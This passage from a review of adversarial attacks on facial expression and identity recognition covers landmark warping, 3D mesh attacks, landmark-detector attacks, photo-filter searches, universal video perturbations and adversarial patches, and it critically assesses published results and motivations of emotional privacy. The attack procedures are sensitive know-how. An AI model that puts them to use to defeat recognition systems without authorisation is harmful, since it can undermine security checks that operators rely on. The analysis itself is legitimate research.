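The improvement is better supported than the explanation for it. Li and Shao show in pictures that identity recognition models concentrate on different features, but they don't measure the difference. *AdvBiom* came to nearly the opposite conclusion after training a network to fool FaceNet. The network learned to alter areas such as the eyebrows, eyeballs and nose, and its perturbations also worked well against ArcFace. The researchers took this as a sign that face matchers attend to similar regions. *Adversarial Identity Injection for Semantic Face Image Synthesis* (2024) likewise infers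 considerable overlap from the success of its attack across models.

Partial overlap would fit all of these results. Shared features would let an ordinary attack transfer to some extent, and covering more features would improve transfer a little. But the gain may also come from the choice of layer. The momentum attack and LGC both target the network's final output, whereas the new attack disrupts a middle layer, and middle layers are more alike across models than early or late ones. Without a comparison against other middle-layer attacks, it isn't clear how much the combined map contributed.

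A mask covering the eyes, nose and mouth could transfer better from one expression classifier to another than a mask covering only the pixels to which the first is most sensitive. It would be somewhat less effective against the first classifier, but it would alter features that the second might use. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Important regions need not be sensitive

Occlusion experiments measure a region's importance, or how much the output changes when the region is covered. An attack with a small perturbation budget depends on the region's sensitivity, or how much the output changes when its pixels shift slightly. Importance and sensitivity can differ even in the simplest classifier.

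The toy picture shows how. The table gives the size of each pixel's effect on the gap between fear and surprise, ignoring its direction.

| Pixel | Effect of one step | Effect of turning it black (0) | Effect of turning it mid-grey (128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.10 | 12.0 | 0.8 |
| 80 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 55 | 0.08 | 4.4 | 5.8 |

The first pixel is the most sensitive. Covering each pixel with black changes the output most at the first pixel, but covering each with mid-grey changes it least there, because the first pixel was already almost mid-grey. The effect of covering a pixel is its sensitivity multiplied by the difference between the pixel and its replacement, so the ranking depends partly on the colour of the patch.

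Real networks add a further complication, because their response to a feature can level off. Suppose a classifier measures the shape of a smile as m and the difference in brightness between two patches of cheek as c. Happiness leads surprise by

min(m, 4) + 5c − 2.

In a picture of a broad smile, m is 10 and c is 0.2, so happiness leads by 3. Hiding the mouth sets m to 0 and puts surprise ahead by 1. Hiding the cheek sets c to 0 but leaves happiness ahead by 2. By this test, the mouth is important and the cheek hardly matters.

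An attacker who can lower either measurement by 0.7 gains nothing by lowering m to 9.3, because the gradient with respect to m is zero above 4. Lowering c to −0.5 puts surprise ahead by 0.5. Altering the cheek works because it can create false evidence, whereas covering the cheek only removes the evidence it held. An attacker who can make much larger changes could also succeed through the mouth by lowering m below 1.

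The opposite error can occur when two regions provide the same evidence. If both corners of the mouth indicate a smile, hiding one may barely affect the label because the other remains visible. The classifier could still be sensitive to small changes at both corners, so a test that covers one corner at a time would underestimate that sensitivity.

The gaze experiment of Xu and colleagues is an example from a real network. Changing the low-attention parts of the face worked better than changing the nose or mouth, though partly because those parts cover a larger area. For expression classifiers, PASM provides only indirect evidence. Erasing the area around the most damaging pixel made slightly better training pictures than erasing a random area, which suggests that damaging pixels tend to lie in informative places. The gain was less than one percentage point, which is too small to show how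 closely damaging pixels and informative places match.

No published study appears to have measured how much the important and sensitive regions overlap in an expression classifier, though this would be easy to do. An experimenter could slide a small patch across each face and record how far the correct label's score falls at each position. The 10% of pixels where covering the face lowers the score most could then be compared with the 10% that have the largest gradients. If the two maps were unrelated, the two sets would share about a tenth of their pixels by chance. Repeating the test with black, grey and blurred patches would show how much the result depends on the patch, and running a masked attack on each set of pixels would show which map is more useful to an attacker.

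## Attacks that move facial features or mislead landmark detectors

The attacks described so far change the brightness of pixels but leave the facial features in place. A geometric attack keeps the colours and moves the features, for example by shifting the corners of the mouth. An attacker can also mislead the landmark detector without moving the features, so that the classifier receives a badly aligned face.

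### Moving the corners of a mouth

Let pᵢ be the position of landmark i. The attack adds a small displacement fᵢ = (Δuᵢ, Δvᵢ), which gives the new position

pᵢ' = pᵢ + fᵢ,

and then warps the picture so that whatever was at pᵢ moves to pᵢ'. The loss J now depends on the displacements, so backpropagation can compute how it changes as each landmark moves. The attacker repeats a signed step of size α:

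fᵢ ← fᵢ + α · sign(∂J/∂fᵢ)

In a 224-pixel picture of the smiling woman, one corner of her mouth might lie 82 pixels from the left edge and 160 from the top. Suppose the loss rises by 0.02 for each pixel that this corner moves towards the middle of the mouth and by 0.12 for each pixel that it moves down. Four rounds of half-pixel steps in both directions move the corner from (82, 160) to (84, 162) and raise the loss by about 0.28. Moving the other corner in mirror image doubles the rise to 0.56. The probability of happiness then falls from 62% to 35%. If the other labels keep their proportions, surprise becomes the most likely label at 39%.

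The skin around the mouth has to move too, or the picture would tear. A common solution is the thin-plate spline, which works like a thin metal sheet pinned at the landmarks. It calculates each coordinate of a pixel's new position as

a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ² log rᵢ,

where (u, v) is the old position and rᵢ is its distance from landmark i. The program chooses the a and w values so that every landmark reaches its new position and the sheet bends as little as possible. With 68 landmarks, there are 71 values for each coordinate, or 142 in all.

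Most pixels in the warped picture correspond to points between the original pixels, so the program averages the four nearest ones, giving closer pixels more weight. For a point a quarter of a pixel to the right of one pixel and half a pixel below it, the two left pixels each get a weight of 0.375 and the two right pixels each get 0.125. If the brightness values, from left to right, are 100 and 140 in the upper row and 60 and 80 in the lower row, the result is 87.5. Because this average changes smoothly as the point moves, the attacker can compute gradients through it.

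An attacker can also displace every pixel separately, as *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed for general images. This requires 100,352 displacement values for a 224×224-pixel image. A penalty on local distortion keeps the warp smooth. *SSTA* (2023) confines this kind of warp to the most salient part of the image.

The usual limits on pixel changes don't suit geometric attacks. If a dark lip line with brightness 60 borders skin with brightness 180, moving the line by one pixel changes some pixel values by 120, although a person may not notice. An L∞ limit of 8 would rule out this shift, so geometric attacks limit how far features move instead.

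### Early results on identity recognition

In *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces*, Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2018) attacked a FaceNet model that recognised 10,575 people. They had full access to the model and used dlib's 68 landmarks. Their first attack moved each landmark separately and fooled the model on 99.86% of pictures. It took about an eighth of a second per picture, compared with 27 seconds for the attack that moves every pixel.

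Moving landmarks separately can distort a face badly, so their second attack moved them in five groups: the jaw, the nose, the mouth, and each eye with its eyebrow. It can shift or stretch a group but not rotate it. For a group centred on p̄, the new positions are

pᵢ' = a(pᵢ − p̄) + b,

where a sets the horizontal and vertical stretch and b sets the new centre. This attack succeeded on 99.96% of pictures. Success was lower when the researchers moved only one part of the face.

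| Landmarks that the attack could move | Moved separately | Moved in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nose | 82.5% | 89.4% |
| Eyebrows | 61.9% | 79.5% |
| Eyes | 55.6% | 83.1% |
| Mouth | 49.3% | 77.1% |
| Jaw | 12.5% | 49.3% |
| All | 99.86% | 99.96% |

These figures are a poor guide to expression recognition. An untargeted attack on this model could succeed by producing any of 10,574 wrong names, while one on an expression classifier would have only six wrong expressions to reach. The nose was the most effective single region to attack, but it barely moves in most expressions, so an expression classifier may respond less to its position.

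Grouping also preserves identity better than expression. It stops the attack from bending one corner of the mouth on its own, but the attack can still open the mouth by stretching it vertically. Stretching an eye and its eyebrow vertically widens the eye and raises the brow, which are both signs of surprise.

### When the new label is correct

The main objection to a geometric attack on an expression classifier is that it may change the expression itself. For example, moving the corners of a smiling person's mouth down by two pixels may make the smile fade.

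*RAF* (2022) describes warps named "smile" and "raised eyebrows", which move facial landmarks to keep the commercial system Amazon Rekognition from recognising a person. In one set of examples, the system still recognised the face after either warp at a strength of 0.1 but failed at 0.2. That failure is an error because the warp doesn't change the person's identity, but an expression classifier that detects the new smile has not made an error.

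Limiting how far the landmarks move helps, but the limit has to apply to each landmark. Dabouei and colleagues' first attack instead subtracts a penalty from the loss, equal to 100 times the average squared displacement, with coordinates running from −1 to 1. Moving all 68 landmarks by 5% of the picture's width gives a penalty of 1. Moving only the two corners of the mouth that far, about 11 pixels in a 224-pixel picture, gives a penalty of just 0.03 because the other 66 landmarks lower the average. The penalty would therefore do little to stop the attack from creating a false frown.

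Requiring a smooth warp doesn't protect the label either, since real smiles also move the skin smoothly. A stricter rule that forbids movement in the directions real expressions follow would protect it, but would remove most of the attack's effect. If smiling moved the corners of the mouth only up and down, the attacker in the earlier example would have to give up the downward movement and keep only the two-pixel movement towards the middle, and the loss would rise by 0.08 instead of 0.56.

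None of these limits proves that people still see the same expression.

### Sliding points along a 3D face

An attack on a 3D scan can preserve the expression more reliably. A scanner can record a face as a point cloud, a list of positions in space. An ordinary attack can move these points in any direction, which may roughen the skin or fill the gap in an open mouth. *ϵ-Mesh Attack* (Cengiz, Gülşen and colleagues, 2024) instead slides the points along the original surface, so the face keeps its shape, as if the scanner had measured it at slightly different places.

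The surface is a mesh of small triangles, each with one point at its centre. In every round, the attack does the following:

1. Compute the direction in which moving each point raises the loss.
2. Remove the part of that movement that would take the point off the surface. If the triangle lies flat, a movement of (3, 1, 4) becomes (3, 1, 0).
3. If the point has left its triangle, bring it back.

The last step has two versions. Perpendicular projection moves the point to the nearest place in the triangle, while central projection moves it towards the centre until it reaches the edge. In this attack, ε is a fraction between 0 and 1 that shrinks the permitted triangle, so it can't be compared with a pixel budget.

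The researchers attacked two networks, PointNet and DGCNN, with full access to both. They used three datasets, but only Bosphorus has the six basic emotions as labels. CoMA and FaceWarehouse include movements such as "mouth open" and "jaw left". The table gives accuracy before and after 250 rounds. The PGD column covers both the L∞-limited and L2-limited versions, which gave the same result.

| Network and dataset | No attack | PGD | ε-Mesh, central | ε-Mesh, perpendicular |
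|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGCNN, CoMA | 79.2% | 0% | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| DGCNN, Bosphorus | 69.0% | 0% | 3.6% | 0% |
| DGCNN, FaceWarehouse | 99.0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| PointNet, CoMA | 71.7% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| PointNet, Bosphorus | 60.7% | 0% | 19.0% | 7.1% |
| PointNet, FaceWarehouse | 89.0% | 0% | 14.4% | 1.7% |

Cengiz and colleagues report that the perpendicular version confuses DGCNN 99.72% of the time and PointNet 97.06%. Those figures are 100% minus the average accuracy under attack, so they include faces that the networks misclassified even without the attack. If only faces that were originally classified correctly are counted, the average success rates are at least 99.6% for DGCNN and 95.5% for PointNet. PointNet's rate on Bosphorus is about 88%.

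Staying on the surface therefore weakened the attack only slightly, though it needed more rounds. PGD brought accuracy to zero within about five rounds. The average L2 distance between the original and altered point clouds was 0.71 for the perpendicular version, 0.97 for PGD with an L2 limit and 1.28 for PGD with an L∞ limit. Since PGD succeeded so quickly, it might have worked with a smaller budget, which might have narrowed the gap in distance.

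The attack needs an accurate mesh, which Bosphorus lacks, so the researchers estimated the surface from the points. They suspect that errors in this estimate explain the weaker result for PointNet. They also let points move all over the face, so the experiment doesn't show whether moving only points around the eyes, nose and mouth would have been enough.

### Changing the expression on purpose

In *Machine Pareidolia*, Le and Woo (2026) edit a person's photograph so that identity recognition software mistakes them for someone else, and they use a new expression, usually surprise, to disguise the edit. This isn't an attack on expression recognition, because "surprise" is the correct label for the edited face.

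MAP retrains a diffusion model, a type of image generator, with two main goals. The first is to make identity recognition models match the edited face to the target person. The second is to make the picture fit the phrase "a photo of surprised face", as measured by CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text. When the two goals require conflicting updates to the diffusion model, MAP removes the conflicting part of each update. Another term in the training objective discourages changes in each landmark's position relative to the average position of its neighbours. Without this term, eyebrows could partly disappear.

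MAP made the edited face pass as the target in 88.48% of cases, averaged over two datasets and four identity recognition models, each tested in turn as the unseen system under attack. DiffAM, the best of the methods that add make-up, reached 77.88%.

Lenient thresholds may have inflated both figures. Le and Woo set each model's threshold to accept 1% of strangers, but unedited photographs passed as the target in 4.61% of cases on average, and in 12.68% for one model and dataset. This may be because the four target faces resemble many people. But *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) found that researchers in this field have copied the same four thresholds from paper to paper since 2021, and that on whole, unaligned pictures these accept 2.3–5.4% of strangers instead of 1%.

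MAP doesn't need the new expression to fool identity models. In a test with one model and one target, it succeeded on 80.3% of pictures with the expression edit and 85.0% without it. The edit made the pictures more like real photographs, lowering their FID from 24.1 to 21.5. When 25 people compared MAP with earlier methods, they preferred it in 35.7% of cases, and most said they would accept changes of 20% or less.

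### Misleading the landmark detector

Because most systems use landmarks to align the face, errors in a few landmarks can misalign the whole image. Suppose a program aligns faces by the eyes, which are 80 pixels apart, and the detector places one eye 8 pixels too low. The program then rotates the face by about 6 degrees, which moves the mouth, 90 pixels below the eyes, about 9 pixels sideways. *KeyPoint Relative Position Encoding for Face Recognition* (2024) gives examples from identity recognition in which one or two misplaced landmarks changed the alignment dramatically.

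Some expression classifiers also use landmark features as a second input. Georgiou and colleagues list POSTER, POSTER++ and S2D among them. An error in the landmark detector could therefore affect such a classifier through both the alignment and the landmark features.

Many detectors produce a heatmap for each landmark, which shows how likely the landmark is to be at each position, and then choose the peak. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Landmark Breaker*, attack these heatmaps. If hᵢ is the original heatmap for landmark i and hᵢ' the one after the attack, the method minimises

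Σᵢ (hᵢ · hᵢ') / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hᵢ'‖),

which measures how alike the heatmaps are. It takes 20 steps with momentum and may change each pixel value by up to 15 brightness steps.

The researchers tested three detectors on 600 video frames. The table gives the average landmark error as a share of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. HRNet's error without an attack is zero because the researchers used its own output as the correct landmark positions.

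| Detector | No attack | Attack computed on this detector | Strongest attack computed on another detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAN | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| HRNet | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| AVS-SAN | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.09 |

With full access to a detector, the attack moved the average landmark almost the width of both eyes, but it had almost no effect on the other detectors. Randomly resizing the picture during the attack, which often helps perturbations transfer between image classifiers, didn't help. Saving the pictures as JPEGs at 75% quality lowered the error on HRNet from 0.87 to 0.24 but barely affected the attack on AVS-SAN. A single FGSM step barely moved the landmarks of any detector.

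Sun and colleagues designed Landmark Breaker to disrupt deepfakes, which also depend on face alignment, and didn't test it on an expression classifier. The large landmark errors it causes would probably ruin the aligned face, but they would also be easy to detect because the points would no longer form a plausible face. An attacker who wanted a particular wrong label would need smaller, carefully chosen errors. The method doesn't apply directly to dlib's standard landmark detector, which uses decision trees instead of heatmaps.

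Changes other than noise can also mislead landmark detectors. *Benchmarking Shadow Removal for Facial Landmark Detection and Beyond* (2021) adjusts an artificial shadow to increase landmark errors. *SemanticAdv* (2019) increases them by editing attributes, for example by adding glasses or making the skin paler.

### How landmark errors affect expression recognition

The best evidence of how landmark errors affect expression recognition comes from detectors' ordinary mistakes rather than from attacks. In *Impact of Facial Landmark Localization on Facial Expression Recognition*, Belmonte, Allaert and colleagues used videos of 15 people making seven expressions while keeping still or moving their heads. They used landmarks to turn each face to the front, then classified the expression. With hand-checked landmarks, a classifier using features from the CovPool neural network was 74.4% accurate.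 With landmarks from six automatic detectors, its accuracy fell by 2.0 to 9.6 percentage points, or 4.7 on average. A classifier that tracked movement between frames lost 13.3 points on average, probably because the detected landmarks jittered.

A detector's average landmark error did not reliably predict how much accuracy the CovPool classifier lost. TCDCN, one of the two least precise detectors, reduced accuracy the least, while DAN, which was more precise on average, reduced it the most. DAN also failed badly on 7.6% of frames, more often than any other detector, so occasional large errors may matter more than frequent small ones.

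The landmarks around the mouth and eyes had the most influence on accuracy, while those along the jaw and the bridge of the nose hardly mattered. An attacker could therefore concentrate on the mouth and eyes, whereas Landmark Breaker gives every heatmap equal weight. Nobody appears to have measured how much accuracy an expression classifier loses when an attacker chooses the landmark errors.

Alignment can also weaken an attack aimed at the classifier. Parlayıcı and colleagues perturbed whole photographs, then detected, aligned and cropped the faces, as a working identity recognition system would. These steps cut the share of faces hidden by a standard momentum attack from 54.8% to 24.3%. The main cause was resizing at a different scale, which blurred the perturbation's fine pattern. Including alignment in the gradient calculation largely solved the problem. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness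 against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025), also on identity recognition, reports that changing only the face detector cut one attack's success rate from 100% to 22%. An attack that fools an expression classifier on pictures already cropped and aligned may therefore do much worse against a complete system.

### Making alignment harder to disrupt

One response is to train the recognition model on badly aligned faces. *ARoFace* (2024) does this for identity recognition by searching during training for the misalignments that harm the model most. The resulting models did better on both misaligned and well-aligned faces.

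Another defence is to strengthen the landmark detector. *Robust Facial Landmark Detection via Aggregation on Geometrically Manipulated Faces* (2020) combines results from several warped copies of a face. In *Improving Robustness of Facial Landmark Detection by Defending against Adversarial Attacks*, Zhu, Li and colleagues train a detector against a second network that adds visible disturbances to the picture.

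The second network could cheat by twisting the mouth, which would make the original landmark positions wrong. This is the same problem as changing an expression and keeping its old label. Zhu and colleagues reduce it by comparing the areas around the landmarks before and after the change, and giving each altered picture a training weight of

max(0, ln(SSIM + 0.5)).

An unchanged face gets a weight of 0.41, and one with an SSIM of 0.5 or less gets a weight of 0. With this training, a small detector's average error on 300W, a standard set of face photographs, fell from 4.21% to 3.38% of the distance between the eyes. On versions of the same photographs with artificial face masks, it fell from 10.56% to 7.58%. When every altered picture had a weight of 1, the error on the ordinary photographs fell only to 4.04%, so most of the improvement depended on filtering out the misleading pictures.

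Zhu and colleagues didn't test the detector against PGD or Landmark Breaker. Their results show that it handles masks and difficult photographs better, but a perturbation computed from the detector's gradients might still move its landmarks a long way.

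## Photo filters, reusable patterns and patches

Most of the attacks described so far need the classifier's gradients and a new computation for every picture. People who want to stop software from reading their expressions can rarely meet those conditions. They can instead try ordinary photo filters until one works, add a pattern that somebody else has computed, or wear a printed object on the face.

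### Emotional privacy

Some of the strongest objections to software that reads expressions come from workplaces. For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 US workers, who regarded software that infers their emotions as a deep violation of privacy. The interviews also suggested that such software could pressure workers into showing the emotions their employer expects. Fifteen interviews can't show how widespread these views are. Roemmich and colleagues argue for an individual right to "emotional privacy". Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are among the companies that want data on how people feel at work, according to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026).

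The case for privacy holds even if the software is inaccurate, because an employer may act on the belief that a worker is angry when the classifier has only detected a frown.

### Choosing filters by trial and error

Baia and colleagues built their attack from ten filters modelled on Instagram's. Clarendon brightens a picture, for example, and Juno makes its colours more saturated. Each filter has an intensity setting, which adjusts components such as contrast, and a strength s, which blends the filtered picture x* with the original x:

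(1 − s)x + s·x*

If a filter turns a brightness of 120 into 160 and s is 0.5, the result is 140. That shift of 20 steps exceeds the limits of 8 or 16 steps that many other attacks use.

The attack searches for a separate combination of filters for each picture:

1. Start with ten random sequences of three, four or five filters.
2. Create new sequences by joining the start of one to the end of another, and sometimes swap a filter for a random one.
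3. For each sequence, run an inner search that tries slightly different settings and moves towards those that score better.
4. Keep the ten best sequences, old or new, and repeat from step 2 for ten generations.

The score has two parts, and the search tries to minimize both. The first is 0 if the label has changed and 1 if it hasn't, so a picture that nearly changes the label scores no better on this part than one that is far from changing it. The search therefore finds its first success largely by luck. The second part is 1 − SSIM, which is 0 for an identical picture. After its first success, the search can use this part to look for a successful picture that more closely resembles the original.

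The inner search tries five variations in each of three rounds. With ten sequences and ten generations, the attack doesn't need gradients, but it does need roughly 1,500 queries to the classifier per picture.

Baia and colleagues tested the attack on the MobileNetV2 they had trained on AffectNet. They used 80 pictures that the model had classified correctly, ten for each of eight expressions. The attack failed only among the fearful and happy faces, so the last column can be calculated from the overall results.

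| Filters in sequence | Pictures given a wrong label | Success rate | 95% confidence interval | Fear and happiness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73 of 80 | 91.25% | 83–96% | 13 of 20 |
| 4 | 75 of 80 | 93.75% | 86–97% | 15 of 20 |
| 5 | 77 of 80 | 96.25% | 90–99% | 17 of 20 |

The attack works on this classifier, but a difference of four pictures is too small to show that five filters work better than three. Baia and colleagues didn't compare the search with randomly chosen filters. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs might mislabel many heavily filtered ones anyway, so it isn't clear how much the search contributes.

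A user would not want some of the new labels. Surprised faces were mostly labeled as fear, which classifiers confuse with surprise even without an attack. Neutral faces were mostly labeled as sad, which could draw more attention to a worker than the correct label would.

It is also unclear how closely the filtered pictures resemble the originals. Baia and colleagues call most of the SSIM scores "remarkably low" and say that very few exceed 0.3. If those figures are SSIM scores, the filters changed the pictures drastically. However, the search minimises 1 − SSIM, and if the researchers reported that quantity instead, most pictures had an SSIM above 0.7.

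In *Defending Emotional Privacy with Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good*, Al-Maliki, Abdallah and colleagues (2023) chained several attacks on expression classifiers. They report that each stage of the targeted version raised the fooling rate by 48%, with ε = 0.0001. This could mean percentage points, in which case the rate could rise by that much at most twice before reaching 100%, or a relative increase, which would take a rate of 20% to about 30% and then 44%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this ε is so small that saving the image would probably erase the change.

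### One pattern for many videos

A universal perturbation is a pattern that someone with access to a model computes once and other people can add to their own pictures without further computation. Wang's universal landmark pattern did this for identity recognition. In *AdverFacial*, Low, Tanvy and colleagues (2022) made a universal perturbation for videos of micro-expressions, which are involuntary facial movements that last between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second, often while someone is trying to hide an emotion. Low and colleagues assume that micro-expressions generally show what a person really feels, a stronger claim than the evidence on ordinary expressions would support.

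AdverFacial adds one colour shift to each frame of the video. It might make every pixel in one frame slightly redder and every pixel in the next slightly bluer. A video of 96 frames needs only 288 numbers, three per frame, whereas changing every pixel value separately would take more than 14 million. The program finds the shifts as follows:

1. Start with no change.
2. Take each training video in turn. If the classifier still gives it the original label, find the smallest extra change that alters the label and add it to the pattern.
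3. If the pattern exceeds the budget, shrink it to fit.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the pattern fools the classifier on a chosen share of the videos.

The program works on dynamic images, each of which condenses a video into a single picture that records its movement. To make the pattern harder to see, Low and colleagues include a penalty on its size. For a video of T frames, the pattern δ should minimise

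λ · (1/3T) Σ δ² + average loss over the training videos,

where the loss is small when the classifier gives a wrong label, and λ sets how much visibility matters.

The table shows the share of videos that the attacked classifier mislabelled. Low and colleagues compared AdverFacial with adversarial framing, which puts a computed border around the picture and leaves the face unchanged.

| Dataset | Videos in dataset | AdverFacial | Adversarial framing |
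|---|---|---|---|
| CASME II | 256 | 65.5% | 20.1% |
| CAS(ME)² | 206 | 68.0% | 31.7% |
| SMIC | 164 | 62.1% | 18.7% |

The researchers had full access to the classifiers in these tests. They measured transfer between two classifiers, LEARNet and STCNN, on CAS(ME)². LEARNet mislabelled 68.0% of the videos with a pattern computed on LEARNet itself and 55.2% with one computed on STCNN. STCNN mislabelled 69.5% with its own pattern and 62.1% with LEARNet's. The test set was at most a fifth of the 206 videos, or about 41, so the 7-point gap for STCNN amounts to about three videos.

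The fooling rate may also overstate the effect, because it includes any videos the classifier already got wrong, and Low and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy on the unaltered videos.

They give the budget both as 0.031 and as an L2 limit of 2,000. On their pixel scale of −1 to 1, 0.031 is about 4 brightness steps. The L2 limit would allow about 5 steps per value if it applies to a single frame on the 0–255 scale, but they don't say whether it does. They also define a measure of how visible the pattern is but report no scores for it.

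Low and colleagues describe the pattern as making the classifier mislabel all videos from a specific class. If each class needs its own pattern, users would also have to predict which micro-expression they were about to show, which is difficult because these movements are involuntary.

Low, Phan and colleagues later attacked systems that combine several sources of information about emotion (*USURP*, 2023). They found that perturbing any single source could fool standard models. They report a high success rate for their universal attack and better transfer between models than before. Low's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Emotional Privacy* (2025), covers perturbations of video and of systems that combine text, images and video. If changing one source is often enough, people on a video call might protect themselves by altering only the picture, even when the software also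 analyses their words.

Some patterns that interfere with identity recognition are designed to work on all pictures of just one person. *OPOM* (2022) describes a mask that a user generates once and adds to all their photographs and videos. Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, generate varied synthetic pictures of the user from a single photograph and compute the mask from those. Hiding expressions this way would probably be harder, because a person's identity is the same in every picture but their expression changes, so the mask would have to suppress several correct answers instead of one.

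### Optimising a patch

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, such as a sticker, that can change the pixels it covers by any amount. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) traces physical attacks on identity recognition back to printed spectacle frames. Later researchers used hats, stickers and make-up.

A patch has to keep working when the wearer moves, so the attacker optimises its average effect over many situations. *Salient object detection dataset with adversarial attacks* gives the goal as finding the patch p that maximises

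average of log f_t(A(p, x, l, r)),

where A pastes the patch into picture x at location l after a transformation r, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, and f_t is the probability of the target label t. In each round, the program draws a random batch of pictures, locations and transformations, computes the gradient of this average with respect to the patch's pixels, and adjusts the patch.

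Suppose patch A raises the target label's score by 3.0 when it sits exactly in place, but by only 0.2 after a small shift, 0.1 after a turn of the head and 0.3 in shade. Patch B raises it by 1.4, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.1 in the same four situations. Patch A is far better in the first situation, but its average is 0.9 against 1.2 for patch B, so the program selects B.

Printing adds further constraints because printers and cameras alter colours and blur fine detail. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of identity protection, describes one method that corrects for the colour changes and another that penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes the pattern smoother and easier to reproduce.

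A patch on a face can bend around the nose or turn away from the camera, and rotating or resizing a flat picture can't fully imitate this. For identity recognition, *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) simulates the patch on a 3D model of the face and varies the face and the physical conditions. Patches optimised this way worked better in the simulation and on real faces.

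The attacker can also optimise the position of the patch. *Adversarial Sticker* (2021) uses an ordinary sticker and searches only for the best place and angle to attach it. Another method in the survey uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to choose the position and the pattern together.

A patch against an expression classifier would also have to work as the face moves, since a sticker on the cheek stretches and tilts when the wearer smiles. The attacker would therefore need to average over expressions as well as poses and lighting. An attacker seeking privacy would probably choose "neutral" as the target label.

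Choosing where to put a patch is also more awkward than in identity recognition. The mouth is often the most informative region, but a patch over it hides the expression from people too, so its effect is partly due to occlusion. A patch on the forehead leaves the expression visible but has to outweigh the evidence from the eyes and mouth. Spectacle frames may be a reasonable compromise, since they sit close to the brows and eyelids without covering the mouth.

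### The diffusion-made patch

In *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches*, Sayyafzadeh, Chi and Bernadin (2026) wanted to make patches that blend into the face. They used FGSM to compute adversarial noise, then passed the patch through a diffusion model, which made it look more natural. They then blurred the patch and pasted it into photographs of celebrities. The patch was 50 × 50 pixels and covered about 6% of a 178 × 218 image.

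Expression recognition is a prominent part of the researchers' motivation. They call facial emotion classification particularly susceptible to attack, and they describe a stage called "emotion poisoning", in which patches alter the output of emotion recognition. But their measurements concern other tasks, and they do not report any expression classifier's accuracy with or without a patch.

| What Sayyafzadeh and colleagues tested | Result |
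|---|---|
| Identity classification | Attack succeeded in 81.11% of tests |
| Transfer to other models | 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Similarity to the original picture | Average SSIM of 0.94 |
| Captions written by a language model | Accuracy of 92% before and 41% after "poisoning" |
| Expression classification | No result |

Even the fall in caption accuracy isn't clear evidence about the patch, because a separate program edited the captions by replacing words, altering the grammar and inserting unexpected elements. At least part of the fall came from those edits rather than from changes to the face.

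The identity results are also hard to interpret. Another table gives the transfer score as 0.39 instead of 0.62. It also compares the patch with three earlier studies, but the papers cited for them are about recognising scenes in degraded pictures, the design of an image classifier, and adversarial examples in general, so the comparison can't show that the diffusion-made patch outperforms other face patches.

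All 500 patched pictures had an SSIM below 0.98, the researchers' threshold for detection. Computing SSIM requires the original picture, which someone watching a live camera doesn't have.

### The missing physical test

No published study appears to have reported results from testing a printed or worn object against an expression classifier. Sayyafzadeh and colleagues credit two earlier papers with patch attacks on such classifiers, one of them under real-world conditions, but they give no figures from either, and neither paper is easy to trace. Baia and colleagues list printed spectacle frames among earlier attacks on emotion recognition, but that attack targeted identity recognition. The few-pixel attack in *Adv-Triplet Loss for Sparse Attack on Facial Expression Recognition* (2023) targets expression classifiers, on CK+ and another posed dataset, but it uses gradients to alter individual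 pixels in digital pictures.

Worn patterns can fool identity recognition systems in physical attacks. Hwang and colleagues hid a patch in a pair of glasses, and the system failed to recognise the wearer in 81.77% of physical tests. It misidentified the wearer as a chosen other person in 63.85%. The rates in digital tests were lower, at 57.99% and 46.78%. Hwang and colleagues found that the success rate also depends on how many people are in the database, so the higher physical rates don't mean that printing improves a patch.

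The forehead patch in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* worked on ten participants, including against a FaceNet model that the researchers hadn't used to make it. They compared it with a patch of random noise and a piece of another person's forehead. An experiment on expressions would need similar controls, because any object on the face can cause errors by hiding part of it. Participants could make each expression with no patch, with a plain patch, and with the computed patch in the same size and place as the plain one. Only the difference in errors between the plain and computed patches would measure the adversarial effect.

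### Protection against a classifier that changes

A user seldom knows which classifier will analyse a picture, and Baia and colleagues tested their filtered pictures only on the model that had guided the search. AdverFacial's patterns transferred to other models, but a fooling rate of 55% still leaves many expressions readable. If each video had an independent 55% chance of fooling the classifier, the chance that five videos would all fool it would be about 5%. A person who wants to keep a day's reactions private therefore needs a much higher rate than an attacker who needs one success.

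The operator can also adapt to a known method. AdverFacial shifts a whole frame by the same amount d, so the frame's average colour rises by d as well. Subtracting the average from every pixel removes the pattern:

(x + d) − average(x + d) = x − average(x)

The perturbation is gone, except where the program clipped values at the ends of the brightness range. The operator would have to retrain the classifier on frames with their average colour removed, but wouldn't need to know any user's pattern. Photo filters are equally public, and an operator could add filtered faces to the training pictures, which is a form of adversarial training.

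Research on identity recognition suggests that this is a serious problem. In *On the (Im)Practicality of Adversarial Perturbation for Image Privacy*, Rajabi, Bobba and colleagues (2021) fooled identity systems with more than 85% of pictures using one protection method and more than 90% using another, but they also found an effective countermeasure to the first.

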